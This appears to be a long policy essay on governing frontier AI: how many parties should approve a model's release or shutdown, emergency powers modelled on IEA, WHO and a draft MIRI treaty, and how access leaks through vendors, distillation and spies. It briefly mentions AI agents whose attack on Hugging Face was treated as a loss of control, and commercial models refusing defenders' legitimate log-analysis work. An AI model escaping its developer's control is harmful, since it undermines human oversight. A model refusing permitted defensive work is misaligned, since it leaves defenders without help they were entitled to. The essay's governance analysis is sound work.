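Suppose that safe and dangerous systems are equally common, and that running a dangerous one does 100 times as much harm as doing without a safe one. For a release, β is then 100, and four of the five parties should have to agree. For a shutdown, the gain and the loss swap, so β is 1/100 and two parties should be enough. Both thresholds favor leaving the system off. Requiring unanimity for a release, or letting any single party order a shutdown, would make sense only if the ratio of harms were above 729. If only one system in a hundred were dangerous, a simple majority would be the right threshold for both decisions at a harm ratio of 100.

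The case for the asymmetry is stronger for published weights, because nobody can recall them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that users can also remove the safeguards. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say that an emergency shutdown is fairly straightforward for a system confined to data centres. If the system has spread to personal computers, the options they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, and they are unsure whether any of them would work.

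Publishing a model's weights ends everyone else's right to stop it, so it should need more consents than offering the model over the internet. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug. She can move it to the next stage on her own judgement because later trials are meant to catch side effects. A hosted model that others can switch off is a little like that drug, but once weights are published, there is no later stage at which anyone can withdraw them. Armstrong thinks institutions usually limit the unilateralist's curse through later checks of this kind, but names future AI among the areas where they may not.

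At least one detailed proposal, Forethought's plan for an international project, already has this asymmetry. It would require two supermajorities for major decisions but give the leaders of every founding state access to switches that shut down the data centres.

### When the parties make the same mistakes

In larger councils the gap between the two thresholds almost disappears as a share of the votes. With the same ratio of 100, a council of 15 should require nine votes to release and seven to stop, and a council of 193 should require 98 to release and 96 to stop. These figures depend heavily on each party erring independently, since 193 independent judgements would be an enormous amount of evidence.

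Governments would often rely on the same safety tests, perhaps the developer's own. Suppose that a flawed test causes all five parties to err together in 5% of cases, and that each party's separate mistakes bring its total error rate to 10%. The chance that they release a dangerous system under unanimity rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20. Under majority rule it is also about 1 in 20, so requiring five consents instead of three reduces the risk very little. A right to stop is also less effective, because in those cases none of the five sees a reason to use it. If any one party may release, however, the risk falls from 41% to 28%, because the errors now tend to coincide. With perfectly correlated errors, every rule in the table would fail 10% of the time.

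Correlation within blocs reduces the number of independent judgements. If 193 states voted in five equal blocs, each following one leader, the council would have only five. A release would then need four blocs, or about 155 states, and a shutdown would need two, or about 77.

The choice of voters can also tilt the result. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a majority vote among those able to take the step, but note that some actors lack the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea and never prepared for it. If only frontier developers and their home governments vote on a release, the count leaves out those who stayed away from the technology because they considered it dangerous. This is a reason to give some excluded states a vote on releases, though it does not show that they would judge well.

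### Shutdowns that do harm

A mistaken stop can do significant harm, which weakens the case for a low threshold for stopping. The June 2026 order cut off the cyber defenders and infrastructure providers who had access to Mythos 5, as well as biology researchers, whom Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* lists among its users. A law-firm guide in National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned companies that their own tools, customer workflows and autonomous agents might be calling the suspended models in the background. If a hospital's admissions system had been among them, the stop would have caused a small emergency.

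Repeated reviews make a mistaken stop more likely. Suppose the five parties review a safe model every month, and their errors each month are independent of earlier ones. If any one party can stop the model, it has about a 1 in 550 chance of running for a year without interruption. The chance is 36% if two must agree to stop it, and 90% if three must agree.

A stop needs limits on its scope and duration. For example, two parties might be able to close a model to new users or disable its hacking skills, while cutting off hospitals would require a majority. The rule for switching a model back on matters just as much. If restarting counted as proceeding, and so needed four of five votes, two mistaken parties could keep a safe model off indefinitely. The US government's stop became a veto in much the same way. A stop that lapses unless a majority renews it would avoid this problem.

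### Releases that cannot wait

After the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face's engineers had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they first tried refused the task because the records contained real attack commands, so the engineers finished it with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. Commey (2026), who describes the episode in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cautions that nobody measured how often such refusals occur or how much difference the open model made. Still, a council that had kept every model of that kind from the public would have hindered the defenders during the emergency.

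A council can give defenders access to a model without releasing it to everyone. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory that chooses when attackers and defenders get its new system. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, whereas an attacker needs only a working exploit. Releasing the system to both at once lets attackers keep this advantage, and an embargo leaves both with the previous generation of models. Giving defenders the system first worked best. The capability figures came from a panel of language models, so the result is better evidence for giving defenders access first than for any particular length of head start. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview before its public release to fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

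Hosted access for named defenders is a smaller step than publication, so it can reasonably require fewer approvals. Commey adds that the head start this gives defenders is useful only if they install their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

### Hostile votes and outside rivals

The calculations so far assume honest mistakes, but a state may maliciously vote to stop a rival's safe system. If any one of five parties can order a stop, such a state succeeds every time. If two must agree, it needs at least one of the other four to vote for a stop by mistake, and it succeeds 34% of the time. If three must agree, it needs at least two mistaken votes and succeeds 5% of the time. The possibility of hostile votes is therefore a good reason to require more than one party to order a stop.

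One good reason to deny anyone a veto over shutdowns is that the owner of a dangerous system may refuse every time. If shutdown requires a unanimous vote, the vote can then never stop the system. If two of the five votes are enough, the other four voters fail to stop it only 0.4% of the time. States may also try to halt a rival's project without any legal right. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage one another's destabilising AI projects. A vote that requires a second state's agreement seems fairly mild by comparison.

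A rival outside the agreement is harder to deal with, because a veto over release binds only the members. According to UK AI Security Institute figures that Commey cites, leading open-weight models in July 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Withholding a model may therefore delay a capable adversary by only months, while small defenders who cannot find or run a substitute go without. But it also keeps the model from casual attackers, who have no substitute either, so either withholding or releasing the model could turn out to be safer.

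The harm from a delay depends on what the veto covers. A company that has to postpone a release loses customers, but it can keep training, so it need not lose its technical lead. A veto over training would directly take away that lead. Publishing the weights would give rivals a copy of the model, so competition is a poor argument for making that step easier and a better one for lowering the threshold for training or hosted release.

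### Lives, leads and the number of voters

The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general consent, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, have often done great good. It warns that a principle of conformity would slow progress everywhere. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved on history. Applied to AI, the objection is that every month without a safe model may deprive patients of a treatment or a country of its lead. But another of the essay's heroes, Stanislav Petrov, fits the asymmetry between the two vetoes rather well. In 1983 the Soviet officer held back on his own by declining to report an apparent American missile launch as a real attack.

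If delay causes deaths, z₁, the gain from releasing a safe system, is larger. This lowers β and therefore the number of consents a release should need. The effect on β is the same for a council of two as for one of 193, because β does not depend on the number of voters. Someone who thinks that most models are safe and that delay is deadly should therefore want a lower threshold, whoever is voting. Limiting the vote to two governments that can each refuse would be a poor way to lower it, because release would then require every voter's consent.

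This reply assumes that all the voters weigh the gains and losses alike. A state that expects little of the profit from a model but a full share of the danger will reasonably want more safeguards than the state whose companies sell it. Giving such states a vote could make releases rarer even if no voter misjudged the gains or losses.

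## Emergency powers granted in advance by a broad body

The main reply to the objection that a broad body would act too slowly is that it can authorize emergency action in advance, so it does not have to vote during a crisis. The body, which could include every member of the United Nations, decides beforehand what counts as an emergency, who may act, and how far they may go. When an emergency comes, an official or a small staff acts at once, and the broad body reviews the action afterwards. Extra members lengthen the initial negotiations and perhaps the review, but they need not delay the response.

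An emergency power of this kind has six parts. The trigger is the event that activates it, and the holder is whoever may then use it. A list of permitted measures might let the holder suspend a model but not seize a data centre. A time limit ends the measures unless someone renews them. The broad body reviews the holder's actions and decides whether they were proper, and a penalty for misuse gives the holder a reason to care about that decision.

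Requiring the holder of an emergency power to win a majority before acting brings back the delay the power was meant to avoid. But if the holder can act first and critics need a majority to stop the action, it continues while they collect votes.

### Article III of a draft treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a draft treaty online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book on why they expect AI far more capable than humans to destroy humanity. The treaty would spread power more widely than MIRI's other draft, which has a two-member council. *Article III* creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference in which every member state has one vote. The conference elects ten of the 15 members of an Executive Council. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but without the veto they have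 there. The Executive Council appoints a Director-General, who runs the technical staff.

The Director-General normally proposes changes to the technical rules and waits for the council to decide. In urgent cases where inaction poses a security risk, she can change three of them immediately: the limit on computation in a training run, the size of the computer clusters that the treaty covers, and the boundaries of the research it restricts. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of members present and voting, with a quorum of two thirds. The council can recall the Director-General by a two-thirds vote.

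Here is how one incident might go, with invented times and votes. The limit on training runs is assumed to be 10²⁴ computing operations.

- Hour 0: Researchers post a new training method online. It seems to need only a tenth of the usual computation, so a permitted run could now produce the kind of system that the limit was supposed to prevent.
- Hour 6: The agency's staff reproduce enough of the result to believe it.
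- Hour 9: The Director-General lowers the limit to 10²³ operations and adds the method to the restricted research. Both changes apply at once, and two laboratories with larger runs under way have to stop them.
- Hour 10: She asks the council for its approval, and the 24 hours for consensus begin.
- Hour 34: The government that hosts one of the laboratories still objects, so the council votes. Of 13 members present, eight approve, four refuse and one abstains. The changes stay in force.

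The new limit applied for 25 hours before anyone voted on it. In the earlier model of delay, the tenth reply from 15 states arrives after about 25 hours on average, so a council that had to wait for its quorum of ten before acting would have been delayed by about that long. If the rules had required unanimity, the objecting government would have blocked the change.

Under the draft, six members who oppose a change would lose to nine supporters if they attended and voted, but they could make the change lapse after 30 days by staying away, because nine members are one short of a quorum. The article leaves unclear whether the Director-General could then reissue the same change, and so keep it in force a month at a time without the council's approval.

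A larger gap is that all three powers change rules, and none allows the body to order a running system switched off. A lower limit on training would not have affected the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI had already trained them. A body that wanted to respond to such an attack would have to include shutdown orders in the list of permitted measures.

### Action unless enough members object

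Governments have accepted similar arrangements in other fields. After the oil embargo of 1973, a group of oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (as amended, 2018), requires every member to cut consumption by 7% and share the available oil if the group's supplies fall short by 7% of its normal consumption. If the shortfall reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. The agency's secretariat decides whether the shortfall has reached a threshold, or soon will.

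A committee of members then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report. The governing board has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to decide. The measures stand unless a special majority votes to cancel or soften them. If they stand, members have 15 days to carry them out. Cancelling the measures takes more support than restoring them, which an ordinary majority can do at any time.

The treaty also covers the case where the secretariat fails to act. Any member can request a finding, and if none comes within 72 hours, that member can take the matter to the committee and then to the board, where an ordinary majority can start the measures. *Article III* has no equivalent, so a timid Director-General could fail to respond to an emergency.

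Confirmation takes eight days if every step takes the maximum time. That is far too long for an intrusion that lasts three days, so an AI agency could borrow the voting rule but not the timetable. The IEA's largest release of oil did not test the rule either. Petroleum Australia's *Governments authorise record release of oil reserves amid Middle East conflict* dates the start of that crisis, which choked off exports through the Strait of Hormuz, to 28 February 2026. On 11 March, a day after an extraordinary meeting, the IEA announced that its 32 members would make 400 million barrels available from their emergency reserves. Eleven days is quick for 32 governments, but they were unanimous, as Business Day's *IEA members agree to record strategic oil reserve release to tame prices* (2026) reported, so the release shows little about what happens when some members object.

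The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster reversed rule. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The 41 governments on the executive council can stop it only if three quarters of them vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. If the request was an abuse, the council considers whether to penalize the accuser by making it pay for the inspection. Yet no government demanded a challenge inspection in the first 25 years after the convention took effect in 1997, perhaps because each feared a demand in return. Governments might be just as reluctant to accuse the United States or China of losing control of an AI system.

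NATO's silence procedure looks similar but preserves every member's veto. Officials circulate a draft decision with a deadline, and the decision takes effect if no member objects in time. In February 2003, France, Belgium and Germany "broke silence" on plans to defend Turkey before the Iraq war. The alliance got around the objection by moving the question to a committee on which France did not sit.

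In the earlier model of delay, 15 states take an average of 80 hours to reach unanimity. Replacing that wait with a 24-hour silence deadline would raise the chance that the decision passes from 46% to about 62%, but only because some objectors would miss the deadline.

### When the holder hesitates

The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency without a vote of the member states. The director-general must consult a committee of experts but need not follow its advice. WHO first exercised emergency authority before the member states had granted it. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) recounts in *International authority and the emergency problematique* that governments could until then effectively veto any WHO announcement of an outbreak on their territory. When SARS, a new form of pneumonia, spread in 2003, WHO publicly criticised China and warned travellers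 against visiting ten areas, in some cases against the will of the governments concerned. The outbreak ended within months, and in 2005 the member states wrote emergency powers into the International Health Regulations.

Delays continued anyway. WHO knew of an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August. In January 2020, its committee on the new coronavirus met on the 22nd and 23rd and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The director-general declared one a week later, by which time confirmed cases had risen from about 600 to almost 8,000.

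No state had a veto over either declaration. Uncertainty about the virus explains part of the wait in 2020, but officials may also have their own reasons to hesitate. Kreuder-Sonnen points out that international organisations depend on their most powerful members, who can withdraw money or question the organisation's authority. For an AI agency, those members would be the United States and China, whose companies it would also have to restrain most often.

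The five arrangements differ mainly in how hard it is to prevent or end the action:

| Arrangement | Who starts the action | What stops it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI treaty | Director-General | no majority in the council | after 30 days, unless a majority approves |
| IEA oil sharing | secretariat, or a majority of the board | special majority against | when supplies recover, unless a special majority extends it |
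| Challenge inspection | any member state | three quarters against | when the inspection is over |
| NATO silence procedure | officials who circulate a draft | one objection | depends on the decision |
| WHO emergency | director-general | no vote of member states | recommendations lapse after three months, unless renewed |

### Writing triggers for AI

When the conditions for using an emergency power are defined exactly, its use depends less on the holder's courage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Some events lead to escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm, such as when a model assists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when model weights are removed from the developer's control, or when the developer loses control over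 a system. The precedent is the WHO's list of diseases, such as smallpox, for which governments must report even a single case.

The team applied these criteria to ten incidents. Five warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three needed no international response. Existing law would often trigger a response later. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then the thief may have made any number of copies.

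Gomez and colleagues also group small harms that have a common cause. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. A single image would not have reached the threshold for severe harm, but the paper treats the whole series as an emergency. The method looks less exact than the flowchart suggests. Gomez and colleagues judged that the deepfakes passed the severity test, yet on a scale with numerical descriptions the deepfakes did not reach the required level in any single category. The same people wrote and applied the criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently.

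Some harms have no clear start or end. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If this harm could trigger emergency powers, they would be in force permanently, but excluding it would miss a serious problem. Gomez and colleagues propose acting when the rate changes unusually, much as financial firms monitor fraud losses.

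Under the paper's criteria, the attack on Hugging Face would probably have been escalated as a loss of control as soon as OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July, but not before. The paper favours mandatory reporting because developers see most early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) want national governments to prepare emergency powers as well, including powers to demand data from companies and temporarily restrict AI systems. Defined conditions would activate these powers automatically, and the courts would set limits on their use. They also call for governments to draft treaties in advance and keep them ready. The United States, for example, had led work on a full draft of a measure to phase down a group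 of refrigerant gases years before governments adopted it in 2016. Bodies that work by consensus could help beforehand by agreeing on risks that no state should accept.

### Emergencies that no one described

Influenza topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the government's pandemic plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to warn against preparing for a few predicted disasters. American planners made a similar mistake in the mid-2000s, when 12 of their 15 national emergency scenarios concerned terrorism. People who write the triggers for AI emergency powers have even less experience to draw on.

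A broad trigger such as "security risk" misses fewer events but lets the holder decide what it means. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* instead requires unanimity for any emergency measure the treaty does not already provide for. This protects members from surprises but restores each member's veto in the cases nobody foresaw. A compromise would let the holder respond to an undefined emergency only with easily reversed measures, such as closing a model to new users, and only for a few days.

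States may also disagree about whether an event meets the definition. For oil, they can largely settle this by measurement, because IEA members routinely supply data on stocks, imports and consumption. Mengesha and colleagues note that AI developers set quite different thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders also have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. An agency without its own evidence could spend the first day of an emergency arguing with the company about whether the definition had been met.

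### Who can reach the computers

The Director-General can order a training run to stop, but someone with access to the data centre has to carry out the order. Mengesha and colleagues observe that cutting off computing power is easier for the state where the computers are. In their pilot study, they rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities against imagined AI crises. All but one of the 13 would usually need preparation before the crisis, and some cases of lost control needed 12 of the 13 at once. At most two people rated each capability, so the figures are provisional, but they suggest that legal power is only a small part of being able to act.

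The comparison with oil is less encouraging here. Every IEA member must hold reserves or an equivalent, so each can contribute something, and each might need help from the others. With frontier AI, most of the burden of an emergency order would fall on two countries, which might get little in return.

The draft treaty relies on force when a government will not cooperate. Article XII allows any member state that has credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence to sabotage the project by hacking, seize its computers or destroy them by military action. The state may use force only as a last resort and must publish its reasons, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Every member state therefore holds the treaty's most dangerous emergency power and judges the evidence for itself. The unilateralist's curse applies, and the most alarmed government could start a war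 by mistake. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but the target may be a non-member that never made that promise.

It would be safer for the host states to pass laws in advance that require data-centre operators to obey the agency's orders. This looks unlikely while the US government opposes any international control of AI. Still, keeping the council small would not solve the problem, because neither the American nor the Chinese government can switch off computers in the other's territory.

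### Whether temporary powers end

States that agree to an emergency power may be unable to get rid of it. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to criminalise support for terrorists, freeze their assets and tighten border controls. Until then it had responded to particular conflicts, but this order in effect made law for the whole world. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, the Council did the same in 2004, 2014 and 2017. Brazil, India and Pakistan were among the states that objected in 2004. But the five permanent members found the power useful, and any one of them could veto its repeal.

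He found a similar pattern in the euro crisis. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund gained the power to review, and potentially veto, Greek economic laws as a condition of lending. In his view, such powers tend to last because the states that benefit from them are usually the strongest, and because rules requiring unanimity or large majorities make them hard to repeal. Emergency powers would also be hard to repeal in a broad body that gives each member a veto over ending an emergency.

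Some emergency powers have shrunk, however. *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, in E-International Relations, summarises Kreuder-Sonnen's later book on the difference. Besides making law after 2001, the Security Council put terrorism suspects on sanctions lists without giving them access to a court. In 2008, the European Union's highest court struck down European measures that applied these sanctions, and the Security Council gradually accepted limits.

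WHO also lost some freedom after it declared swine flu a pandemic in 2009. The declaration activated governments' advance contracts with drug companies, but the disease turned out to be fairly mild. Critics accused the organization of secrecy and of being too close to the industry, and it accepted new rules on conflicts of interest (Vabulas 2020, *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*).

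According to an article in E-International Relations, opponents of an emergency power succeed when they can convince others that it is out of proportion to the danger. This is easier once the crisis has faded, or if the measures violate the rights of individuals. The most powerful states wanted to keep both of the Security Council's new powers, so their support alone does not explain why only one of the two powers survived intact. By this reasoning, emergency limits on AI training could be very hard to remove, because fear of AI may last for years and the limits would mainly restrict companies and governments, not individuals with a right to a hearing. Suspending a widely used model would probably meet stronger resistance.

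This evidence is mostly about powers that organisations improvised, since few have written emergency rules. It therefore partly supports granting such powers in advance, with limits. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, likewise look for institutional ways to contain WHO's emergency powers. But written rules don't guarantee that a body will stay within its powers. The UN Charter already gave the Security Council extraordinary powers, and several international lawyers concluded that it exceeded them in 2001.

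Vabulas objects that a power that outlasts a crisis may simply be a reform. If the normal procedures failed during SARS, restoring them afterwards would have been odd. This objection is fair for WHO, whose members openly revised the regulations, but less convincing for the Security Council, which acquired its lawmaking power without any amendment to the Charter.

The 30-day limit in *Article III* requires supporters of an emergency change to find the votes to keep it, which is better protection than requiring critics to find the votes to repeal it. But the protection ends once the council approves the change, because approved changes don't expire. The drafters could make approved changes expire too, perhaps after six months, and prevent the Director-General from reissuing a lapsed change without new evidence. States that never expect to control the agency have the most reason to insist on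 these terms before they sign.

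## How access leaks as more organisations hold it

An agency that can order AI systems shut down needs its own evidence about them, so its staff would have to see test results and probably use the models. The safety objection's second premise is that access can leak from each new party that holds it. The danger depends on what the party holds, because a company can stop some leaks within minutes but can never reverse others.

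### Leaks that end and leaks that last

Model weights are the worst thing to lose because their theft, like their publication, cannot be undone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. However, running it takes powerful computers, and newer models will eventually overtake it.

Unauthorised use is easier to stop, because the model stays on the company's computers. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used its model Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons. But banned users keep whatever they already learned.

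They also keep the model's answers, which a developer can use to train another model. This technique, called distillation, is normal when the owner permits it. Just Security reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Three US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September 2026 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

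According to OpenAI, a copy made this way can keep the original's abilities without its safeguards, so enough unauthorised use can have some of the effects of stealing the weights. The company also says its defences have improved. *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (OKDiario, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, one kind of automated attack on a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The accusers are competitors of the accused or those competitors' government, but if they are right, these leaks came through ordinary customer accounts. Giving a foreign ministry an account on a model that anyone can buy would add very little to that risk.

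Leaked methods for building a model, such as a new training technique, are as hard to recover as leaked weights, because engineers can't be made to forget what they have learned. But the methods are only useful to someone with skilled staff and a lot of computing power, and they may soon be outdated. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

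A leaked test result does damage for as long as it remains true. If it describes a way around a safeguard, the developer can repair the safeguard, just as a hospital can make a leaked list of its software flaws mostly useless to criminals by installing the patches. But if the model's weights are already public, the developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded.

Merely knowing that something is possible can also help a rival, because it shows that the effort is likely to succeed. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. Nobody can withdraw such knowledge, but AI companies often publish it themselves. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws, every competitor learned that such a model could be built.

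### The counting argument

Suppose that n parties have access and that each, independently, has a probability p of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak has the same form as the chance of a mistaken release under the unilateralist's curse:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder independently has a 1% chance of a leak within a year (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), the chance of at least one leak in that year is 10% for 10 holders, 33% for 40 and 78% for 150.

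The formula uses the same leak probability for every holder, but some are more careful than others, so which organisations get access can matter more than how many do. One careless holder with a 20% chance of leaking is more dangerous than 150 careful holders with a 0.1% chance each, because the chance that at least one of the 150 leaks is only 14%.

Leaks are also correlated, because organisations often share a cloud provider or contractor. In the middle column of the table below, each holder has a 0.5% chance of leaking on its own, and all depend on one contractor that has a 0.5% chance of leaking. Each holder's total risk is still about 1%, but the group's risk grows more slowly as holders are added.

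| Holders | 1% each, independent | Half the risk from a shared contractor | 0.1% each, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 40 | 33% | 19% | 4% |
| 150 | 78% | 53% | 14% |

Security can also rise with n if the owner demands more of its partners as the group grows. For 150 holders to be as safe as a group as ten with a 1% risk each, each would have to cut its own risk to about 0.07%, a requirement that is hard to meet. Growth could just as well weaken security, since the same staff would have more accounts to watch.

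A decision about widening access should also count only the risk that the newcomers add. If the existing holders already have a probability q of leaking, m newcomers raise the total by

(1 − q)[1 − (1 − p)ᵐ]

Ten newcomers who each have a 1% risk of a leak add about five percentage points to the overall risk if the present holders' risk is already 50%, and almost ten if it is close to zero. The smaller increase is an awkward argument for people who favour wider access, because it works best when the present holders are bad at keeping secrets.

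The physicist David Robert Grimes used a similar model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to ask how long a large conspiracy could stay hidden, but he counted people instead of organisations. He estimated the risk from three secrets that had come out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which officials left men with syphilis untreated. His lowest estimate was about 4.1 leaks per million people per year. At that rate, a secret known to 2,521 people has a 5% chance of coming out within five years. At the same rate, if 40 organisations each let 1,000 employees use a model, the chance of a leak would be about 15% a year, or about 56% with 200 such organisations.

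Critics objected that Grimes had estimated his rate only from secrets that had come out, and nobody can count those still being kept. In some of his curves, the chance that a secret had already come out also fell as the conspirators died, which is impossible. His estimate is also a poor guide to AI because in all three cases an insider exposed something he thought was wrong, whereas a spy sells a secret and hopes nobody notices. The rate could be too high or too low for AI.

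### Outsiders in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first real test of limiting access to a dangerous model, and the test went badly for Anthropic. About 50 outside organisations had access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners and mentions more than 40 additional organisations, though press reports often gave the total as 40.

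Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They had reportedly got in through a contractor's environment, and had apparently not used the model for cybersecurity. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company added that it had found no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems.

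David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the more organisations Anthropic added, the more likely it was that someone unsuitable would get in. He also pointed out that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access.

According to the published account, the leak came through one of the vendors that Anthropic uses in developing its models, not through any of the partners. Anthropic would have needed vendors even if it had invited no partners. Lindner's point about people is still a good one, and the incident is a reason to count everyone who can reach a system, including the owner's contractors. But it is little evidence of how risky the invited organisations were.

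Lindner also thought that if a random online forum could get in, China already had too. He offered no evidence. But if he was right, additional partners could hardly have leaked anything to China that it didn't already have.

The White House asked Anthropic not to expand the programme, partly because it feared the model's hacking skills would get into the wrong hands and partly because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic expanded it anyway on 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before it got access. They reportedly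 included NATO and SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, according to Panchbhai's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand*.

If each organisation had a 1% yearly risk of leaking, the expansion from 50 to 200 organisations within two months would have raised the yearly risk of at least one leak from 39% to 87%. None of the new organisations gained a vote on what Anthropic did with the model, and the power to decide stayed with one company and one government. Keeping the number of decision-makers small therefore does not limit how many organisations could leak.

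### Spies in the Manhattan Project

People who argue that foreign partners leak usually cite the history of nuclear weapons. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use an atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over the bomb's use, but Britain consented in July 1945. The agreement also allowed British scientists to join the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

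Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission, worked at Los Alamos, where the project designed its weapons. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Americans had accepted British assurances about his background, which shows how the security of a shared project can depend on its least careful member.

Fuchs could betray the design because he worked on it. If Britain had held its veto but sent no scientists, he would have been no use to Moscow as a source on bomb design. Excluding the British would not have kept the design secret, though. Three other known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, were Americans, and Hall independently passed on the principle of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and historians have generally estimated that espionage saved it a year or two.

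People with a part in decisions can leak too. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington, spied for the Soviet Union while he helped run the Combined Policy Committee, through which the United States, Britain and Canada coordinated their atomic policies. His position gave him access to valuable information about uranium supplies, which could help Moscow judge how many bombs the Americans were able to build. But a committee secretary with figures on uranium ore could do much less to help the Soviet Union build a bomb than a physicist with the design.

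The Quebec Agreement also supports the safety objection. Britain wanted both a veto and places for its scientists inside the project, and the agreement gave it both. States that gain a vote over frontier AI may likewise ask for places in the laboratories, and the more technical knowledge those places offer, the closer the comparison with Fuchs becomes.

### The theft from URENCO's contractor

In the 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly developed centrifuges to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium enriched to a low level fuels power stations, and the same machines can enrich it further for bombs. The three governments backed a company, URENCO, whose founding treaty gave each of them a say in how the technology could spread.

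Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for an Amsterdam laboratory contracted to URENCO's Dutch partner. In 1974, at the enrichment plant in Almelo, he translated German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and later led the programme that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. His network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya gave up its equipment in 2003, but nobody could be sure how many copies of the designs remained elsewhere.

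Pakistan had no vote in URENCO, and Khan stole the centrifuge designs through his job at a contractor with access to the technology, not from officials who had a vote. People reportedly got into Mythos Preview through a vendor too. But sharing among URENCO's three members made Khan's theft worse. He could read the German designs in the Netherlands because the partners had pooled their work. If each country had kept its designs to itself, he would probably have left with only the Dutch ones.

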